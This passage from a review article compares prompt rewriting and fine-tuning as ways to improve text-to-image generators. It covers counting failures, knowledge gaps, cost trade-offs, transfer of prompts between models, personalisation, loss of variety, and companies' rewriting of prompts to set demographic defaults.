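| Wrong relation | 27.1% | 27.7% | 0.084 |
| Wrong attribute | 23.0% | 24.5% | 0.061 |
| Error in the image as a whole | 7.2% | 26.5% | 0.075 |
| Wrong count | 6.4% | 27.0% | 0.094 |
| Missing or illegible text | 4.4% | 22.5% | 0.048 |
| Wrong action | 1.5% | 29.0% | 0.114 |
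| Wrong style | 0.6% | 26.3% | 0.080 |

Lettering has the lowest repair rate and the smallest gain, as we would expect if the generator were the limit. But the differences between failure types are small, and the counting method hides some of them. TARA keeps or rejects each image as a whole, so every failure in a prompt gets the same result. If TARA keeps an image that adds a missing vase but still shows the wrong number of cups, the cup error is also counted as repaired.

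TARA kept 20% to 21% of lettering repairs on the two Stable Diffusion models and 25% to 27% on FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro. That difference is smaller than the paper implies when it describes lettering as nearly impossible to repair on Stable Diffusion and much easier on newer generators.

Some images that a revised prompt appears to fix improve only by chance, because they were regenerated with a new seed. When Wu and colleagues tested VisualPrompter on Stable Diffusion 2.1, they also regenerated the faulty images without changing the prompt, and the prompt-fidelity score rose from 72.1 to 73.8. The full method reached 77.0, so regenerating the images explains about a third of the gain.

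Wu and colleagues blame most of VisualPrompter's remaining failures on the generator, especially in scenes with several objects. In other cases the checker wrongly accepted an image, so the system never tried to repair it. On the weakest generator, rewriting even made prompts about human poses and lettering slightly worse:

| Generator | Poses: raw | Poses: rewritten | Lettering: raw | Lettering: rewritten |
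|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65.9 | 61.5 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 66.9 | 71.1 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.3 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 88.1 |

They suggest that Stable Diffusion 1.5 handles human poses and long descriptions poorly. If so, describing the position of each arm and leg in more detail gives the model more to get wrong. The same kind of prompt rewrite helped both of the more capable generators.

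In *ConceptMix++*, optimised prompts helped most with shape on DALL-E 3 (11.5 points), with position and size on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (just over 12 points each), and with texture on Playground v2.5 (11.9 points). The smallest gains, between 1 and 3 points, were in drawing the requested objects at all, which the generators already did well. Counting also improved very little, even though its scores started low. The paper points out that a number leaves little room for rewording. A rewriter can describe a position in many ways, but "four cows" already specifies the number exactly.

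The paper also reports that gains shrink for the most complex prompts, and suggests that these prompts reach the limit of what the generators can do. That explanation is less convincing. With eight requirements, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's success rate rose by only 5.6 points, but that nearly doubled it, from 6.7% to 12.3%. When an image must meet every requirement at once, a useful improvement on each one adds few points to a very low success rate.

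### Counting

The strongest claim that prompts can't help comes from Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*. They asked 15 models for between 1 and 15 objects, and five people counted the objects in the images. A model passed if any of its four images had the right number. Even so, nearly every model passed less than 10% of the time when the prompt asked for 11 to 15 objects.

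They then tried four ways of rewording the requests, and all four lowered the average. The original prompts averaged 42% in this part of the study. Asking for a grid gave 34%, writing the number as a product ("3 times 4 watermelons") gave 26%, writing it as a sum gave 23%, and describing positions gave 20%.

This shows that four fixed templates made results worse, a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Few captions in a generator's training data would describe a picture as containing "3 times 4 watermelons". The researchers didn't search for good wordings or adapt the templates to each model, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

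Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, propose a reason why large numbers are so difficult. Suppose an image has room for M separate objects of a given size, and the generator places n objects without coordinating them. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number lost is approximately

n(n − 1) / 2M

If an image has room for 100 objects and the prompt asks for 10, about 0.4 objects are lost to merging on average, and all 10 stay separate 63% of the time. If the prompt asks for 20, about 1.8 are lost, and all 20 stay separate only 13% of the time. Doubling the number requested roughly quadruples the loss. If the generator chooses only among empty places with probability λ, the loss is multiplied by about 1 − λ, and no objects merge when λ = 1.

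A prompt might increase that coordination by asking for a regular layout. Wadhwa and colleagues tested requests for up to 100 objects on nine systems, giving more credit the closer the count was. Prompts that asked for a grid averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for a natural scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. This fits the theory, but they don't report a comparable average for prompts without any layout instruction, so their results don't show that asking for a grid beats simply giving the number. The theory also can't explain images with too many objects.

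The newer open generator in the test, FLUX.2 [dev], was hardly better than SDXL, which dates from 2023. On requests for a single kind of object, FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.560 for up to 25 objects and 0.367 for 26 to 50, while SDXL scored 0.553 and 0.360. Two methods that control the count or the layout during generation did better, at 0.692 and 0.623 for up to 25 objects, but their scores fell just as steeply for larger counts. Half of the prompts also asked for defects such as blurred, merged or cropped objects, so these scores probably understate how well the systems produce the right number of objects in ordinary pictures.

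In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), people counted the objects in pictures that Qwen-Image made from prompts asking for 12 to 30 objects. They found the exact number requested in 21% of the pictures. An automatic detector found that about a third of the pictures formed a complete grid, and the count was right in 37% of those grids and 13% of the other pictures. Regular placement seems to help, but most of the grids still had the wrong number of rows or columns.

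Fine-tuning has clearly improved counting for small numbers. But even after Flow-GRPO training, the generator drew the correct number of objects less than half the time when asked for five or six, so there is little reason to expect it to draw 25 reliably.

### Things the generator has never seen

A generator can also fail because it lacks knowledge, and rewriting the prompt can supply only some kinds of knowledge, such as a fact or the answer to a sum. In *PEvolve*, rewriting with the initial instructions raised accuracy on knowledge-dependent prompts from 33.0% to 66.7%. The generator could already draw the right answers once the prompt described them.

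Appearance is harder to put into words. A new celebrity's face, or a character from a film released after training, may have no description precise enough for a generator to draw a recognisable likeness. Son, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *World-to-Image*, address this by giving the generator pictures as well as words:

1. The system generates an image from the raw prompt and scores it.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, decides whether the prompt needs clearer wording, reference pictures or both.
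3. For better wording, it replaces obscure terms with familiar descriptions. For pictures, it searches the web.
4. The generator, OmniGen2, accepts images as input and draws from the new prompt and the references together.
5. The system scores the result, repeats the process if necessary and returns the best image.

They tested it on 100 prompts about memes, recent news, popular culture, celebrities and niche subjects, many of them more recent than the generator's training data. One asks for the streamer Kai Cenat broadcasting from a spaceship. In the table, accuracy is a language model's mark for how well the images matched the prompt:

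| Method | Accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 alone | 75.5 | 0.775 |
| Better wording only | 76.4 | 1.098 |
| Reference pictures only | 79.7 | 0.853 |
| Both | 86.8 | 1.271 |

Better wording alone hardly improved accuracy, but combining it with reference pictures improved accuracy by far more than the sum of the two separate gains. Reference pictures can show what someone looks like, but the text is still needed to put that person in a spaceship. Two results weaken the contrast between words and pictures. Promptist, which only adds words, reached 79.0 for accuracy with the same generator, almost as much as reference pictures alone. The ImageReward score also rose more from better wording than from pictures. Both accuracy and ImageReward are scored by models, which may not know what a recent celebrity looks like either.

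Son and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't add fundamentally new capabilities. OmniGen2's weights stay fixed, and it succeeds because its developers had already trained it to copy from reference pictures. A generator that accepts only text couldn't use a reference picture. Fine-tuning could teach such a generator a new face, but each new person would require more training.

### How firm is the limit?

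Defenders of prompting can reply that many supposed limits appeared only because nobody had searched for a better prompt. Their best example is object placement. FLUX.1-dev seemed fundamentally unable to place objects correctly until Jiao and colleagues' prompt rewriter fixed most of the errors.

Counting may partly follow the same pattern. *PEvolve* developed separate written instructions for each generator. For Seedream 5.0 Pro, a ByteDance model from July 2026, the resulting instructions were to list every object individually. For Qwen-Image-2.0, they were to split the objects into small groups and give a subtotal for each. This grouping is close to the additive template that made Guo and colleagues' results worse on older models. An approach that fails on one generator, or when worded clumsily, may work well on another or with better wording.

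Limits can also disappear when a better generator comes out. In a well-known example from early 2025, users asked DALL-E 3 for a wine glass filled to the brim. It tended to draw the glass partly full however they phrased the request, presumably because photographs of wine seldom show a full glass. Users soon got full glasses from the image model that replaced it in ChatGPT. The trials were informal, so they don't show whether a systematic search would have found a wording that worked on DALL-E 3.

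This reply doesn't cover every case. For example, a generator may keep misspelling lettering even when the prompt quotes it exactly. If the solution is a better generator, someone still had to change the weights.

*PEvolve* also shows the separate contributions of better wording and a better generator. Its general objects test contains difficult requests involving counts, attributes, lettering, negation and counterintuitive scenes. With Tencent's Hy-Image-3.5-preview as the generator, raw prompts scored 48.4 out of 100. Rewriting them with the initial instructions raised the score to 71.5, and the improved instructions raised it to 75.6, so better wording recovered just over half of the points that raw prompts missed.

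From there, the team tried replacing each part of the system in turn, developing new instructions each time:

| System | General objects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Image-3.5-preview with the original rewriter, GLM-5.3-Flash | 75.6 | – |
| Same generator with a more capable rewriter, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.0 | 3.4 |
| Same rewriter with a more capable generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro | 85.8 | 10.2 |

A better rewriter fixed some of the remaining failures, so those were due to wording. Changing the generator helped three times as much. An AI judge produced all these scores. Seedream also differs from Hy-Image in far more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't show what fine-tuning alone would add. It does suggest that, with a competent rewriter, the generator accounts for more of the remaining errors on difficult requests than the wording does.

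### What generators still got wrong in 2026

Even with the improved instructions, every generator that the *PEvolve* team tested made a substantial number of mistakes:

| Generator | Infographics | General objects | Requests that need knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 81.4 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, without its built-in rewriter | 88.8 | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| Hy-Image-3.5-preview | 88.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 |
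| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 95.2 | 85.8 | 75.7 |

Infographics, which older generators could barely attempt, are now the easiest of the three categories, though lettering remains one of their weaker points. Hy-Image's text accuracy rose from 43.7 with raw prompts to 79.6 with improved prompts, while its layout and visual appeal both scored above 94. On general objects, its lowest score was 62.9, for meeting the request's main requirement. Scores on requests that need knowledge vary least between generators, perhaps because success depends mostly on the rewriter, which was the same for all four.

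Large numbers of objects remain the clearest weakness. In Wadhwa and colleagues' *NumBench* tests, all nine systems did poorly above 50 objects, and none of the five commercial services scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100 objects. The scores for the highest counts are less certain, because the detectors' counts agreed well with people's up to 50 objects but only loosely above 75, where people often disagreed with one another too. The OpenAI images were collected in early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so those results don't apply to OpenAI's current model.

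## Cost, access and whose preferences are served

When better prompts and fine-tuning produce images of similar quality, the choice between them depends on other differences. They spread their costs differently, give users different amounts of control and can favour different people's tastes.

### Paying once or paying for every image

A developer pays for fine-tuning once, and the fine-tuned generator then costs no more to run than before. A prompt rewriter adds a cost to every image. The two cost the same after N images, where

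N = training cost / extra cost per image

Suppose fine-tuning takes 1,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, or $2,000 (both the hours and the rate are invented). A rewriter that adds 7.6 seconds per image, as PromptEnhancer's smaller version did in Lin and colleagues' tests, costs about 0.42 cents per image at the same rate. Fine-tuning therefore becomes cheaper after just under half a million images. OpenAI's users, who make 4 billion images a week, reach that number in just over a minute, while someone who makes 100 images a week would need about 90 years.

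N is sensitive to the rewriter's speed, and rises to about 7 million if the rewriter adds only half a second. Training the rewriter also costs money, which reduces the difference in training costs and so lowers N. But a developer who replaces the generator may have to pay for fine-tuning again, so fine-tuning has to recover its cost while the generator is still in use.

### What carries over to another model

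People who use a closed model usually can't change its weights, and they lose access when the company withdraws it. DALL-E 3 deployments on Microsoft's cloud service stopped working after the model's retirement in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, and OpenAI shut down its gpt-image-1 model that October. Users can try their saved prompts on a replacement, but trained weights usually work only with the generator they were trained for. (A text encoder trained with SUBTEXT is a partial exception, since it works in other generators that use the same encoder.)

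Whether an optimised prompt keeps its advantage on another model is a separate question. In 2022, Hao and colleagues described effective prompts as often specific to one model. Later tests have mostly found that they transfer well:

- In *ConceptMix++*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did almost as well with prompts optimised for DALL-E 3 as with prompts optimised for itself. Across all pairs of the three models tested, borrowed prompts beat the original ones in most cases.
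- *PromptEvolver* (2026) searches for a prompt that reproduces a given image. Prompts found with FLUX.2 Klein kept their lead over a vision-language model's descriptions on two fast versions of Stable Diffusion.
- *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested a rewriter trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four other generators. It outperformed competing rewriters, with a large lead on Stable Diffusion 3. The paper credits the variety of its prompts.

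The best evidence on current generators comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*. Their rewriter learns from pictures that are already well designed. A vision-language model describes each picture in detail, and the rewriter learns to produce that description from a short request. GRPO then improves it, with a judge that scores all the images for one request side by side. The team trained the rewriter in two sizes, using Qwen-Image-2.1 as the frozen generator, and then tried it on four others. These are the overall scores on Qwen-Image-Bench:

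| Generator | Raw prompt | Generator's own rewriter | Qwen-Image-PE, 9 billion parameters | Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 54.4 | – | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 50.5 | – | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| Krea 2 Turbo | 49.8 | – | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 51.1 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 59.1 |

The gains on HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein are about as large as those on the generator used in training, and both sizes of the rewriter beat the rewriters made for those models. This counts against the Boogu team's view that each generator needs its own rewriter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their rewriter learned general principles of design. Another possible explanation is that many recent generators train on similar detailed captions, so prompts in that style suit them all. An AI judge scored these results,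 and the human comparisons covered only Qwen-Image-2.1.

### An average taste or one person's

Fine-tuning on pooled choices can turn a small majority's preference into a near-universal default. Suppose 60% of people prefer a photograph of a cherry tree in winter, 40% prefer a painting, and the original generator produces each equally often. In the Bradley-Terry model, that split corresponds to a difference in scores of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the idealised solution on which direct preference optimisation is based multiplies the odds of a photograph by e^4.05, which is nearly 60. The fine-tuned generator would then produce photographs about 98% of the time.

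Those people can still ask for a painting, but users often discover what they want only when they see it. Li, Liao and Holz (2026), in *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, designed a prompt search called APPO for this situation. The user never has to edit a prompt:

1. The user writes a short prompt that names the important objects. A language model expands it in nine different ways, and the generator draws an image from each version.
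2. The user selects the images closest to what they want.
3. APPO keeps the prompts behind those images. It fills half of the remaining places by rewriting rejected prompts to resemble the chosen ones, and the other half by combining and varying the chosen ones.
4. The language model restores anything missing from the original request, and the generator draws nine new images.

If the rewritten prompts become too similar to the chosen ones, APPO makes larger changes in the next variations. This helps it avoid getting stuck on an early idea.

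Sixteen people aged 24 to 28 tried APPO and three alternatives with the image generator SDXL. Of the alternatives, PromptCharm helps users edit prompts by hand, DSPy revises prompts based on written feedback, and the third asks clarifying questions. With each tool, participants reproduced one target image and created one from their own idea, in at most ten rounds.

Participants were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average with APPO, compared with more than six with PromptCharm. The comparison favours APPO somewhat because PromptCharm, unlike APPO, didn't show nine images per round. But participants also spent less time working with APPO than with any of the alternatives, and reported less mental demand and effort. That time excludes waiting for images, which took about 20 seconds per round. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, four rounds cost about 4 cents, so the user's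 time probably matters more than the computing cost.

However, participants felt less able to express themselves because they could only choose images. Two of the 32 attempts with APPO failed. In one, the participant wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember its name. He described a big creature with a long, coiled body, and APPO never found the right one. In the other, the participant chose images with conflicting features, so APPO couldn't identify which features to keep. Li and colleagues had hidden the prompts to measure what choices alone could achieve. Letting users edit the prompts might have helped in both cases.

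### Training on one person's choices

Fine-tuning can also take individual taste into account if the reward depends on the user, u, as well as the image:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ( r(A, u) − r(B, u) )

A personalised reward can favour photographs for one person and paintings for another, instead of treating their disagreement as noise. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) provides 70,000 individual ratings and a model that predicts a user's preferences. The paper reports that this model can consistently steer images towards a user's taste, and that people preferred its photorealistic results to the stylised "AI look" of existing methods. However, preferences remain hard to predict when users strongly disagree, which is when personalisation matters most.

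*Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds the user's likes and dislikes into preference training. One of its example users, "Imaginative Child", likes unicorns, rainbows and bright colours, and the system adds these to helmets, guitars and watchtowers. This approach risks adding things that a user likes in general but doesn't want in a particular image.

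A personal reward model is useful for prompting too, as Kim and colleagues showed with their prompt search. A personalised model needs examples of someone's taste before it can help, while APPO needs none but starts again with each picture.

### Loss of variety

The photograph example also shows how preference training can reduce variety. Researchers measure variety by generating several images from one prompt and averaging the distance between every pair. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses two such distances, LPIPS and DreamSim, both based on features that neural networks extract from images. The paper distinguishes a loss of variety from a loss of recognisable content, since a generator can draw the right subject in almost the same way every time.

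In Zhang and Liu's tests, Flow-GRPO training reduced variety by a third. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that reportedly improves both preference scores and variety, so the loss may be avoidable.

Automatic rewriting can make images more varied, as it did for FLUX.1-dev in PromptRL's tests, but only if each image gets a different prompt. A single rewrite that fixes the lighting, viewpoint and background leaves less to chance, and measurements of how much variety this removes are hard to find. Rewriting could also make different people's pictures more alike by adding the same details to everyone's requests, which comparing images from one prompt wouldn't detect.

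### Who fills in the details

Companies also have to decide what a picture shows when the user hasn't specified it. In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving race or gender. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. OpenAI said only that the technique works "at the system level".

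OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in early test images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to add more varied descriptions of people when rewriting prompts. The rewriting also removed the names of public figures and made branded objects generic. OpenAI acknowledged that this could change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own and conflict with what a user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to non-human things.

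Developers using DALL-E 3 through Microsoft couldn't turn off or customise the prompt rewriting, but they could read the result. The prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", for example, gained a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* had discovered by accident that the rewriting added ethnicities, and wanted OpenAI to publicise the practice. OpenAI's current image generation tool still revises prompts and returns the revised text to the developer. People who use an app built with the tool see that text only if the app shows it.

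Fine-tuning can set similar defaults without producing any text to inspect. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company planned to make its next image model's output more balanced partly by adding more diverse examples to its later training. It also measured the defaults by generating 20 images for each prompt that described a person without specifying these attributes, such as "a doctor":

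| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the same gender in all 20 images | 65% | 54% |
| Prompts with the same racial category in all 20 images | 48% | 15% |
| Expected attributes shown when variation would be wrong | 92% | 97% |

The last row covers requests such as "the founding fathers". The newer model did better on all three measures, but it differed from DALL-E 3 in too many ways to attribute the improvement to either prompting or fine-tuning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from 2026, reports tests for harmful content but no comparable figures on representation.

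Outsiders sometimes can't tell which method a company used. Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people in February 2024, after some pictures were historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed tuning that was meant to show a range of people but didn't account for requests where a range was inappropriate. He didn't say whether that tuning changed the prompts, the weights or both.

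Whether a default comes from a prompt rewriter or from fine-tuning, users can often override it by stating what they want, but removing it is harder. A company can let users switch off a rewriter, though Microsoft didn't for DALL-E 3. With an open generator, users can remove a LoRA, or return to the original weights if the developer has published them. Users of a closed generator can't undo its fine-tuning.
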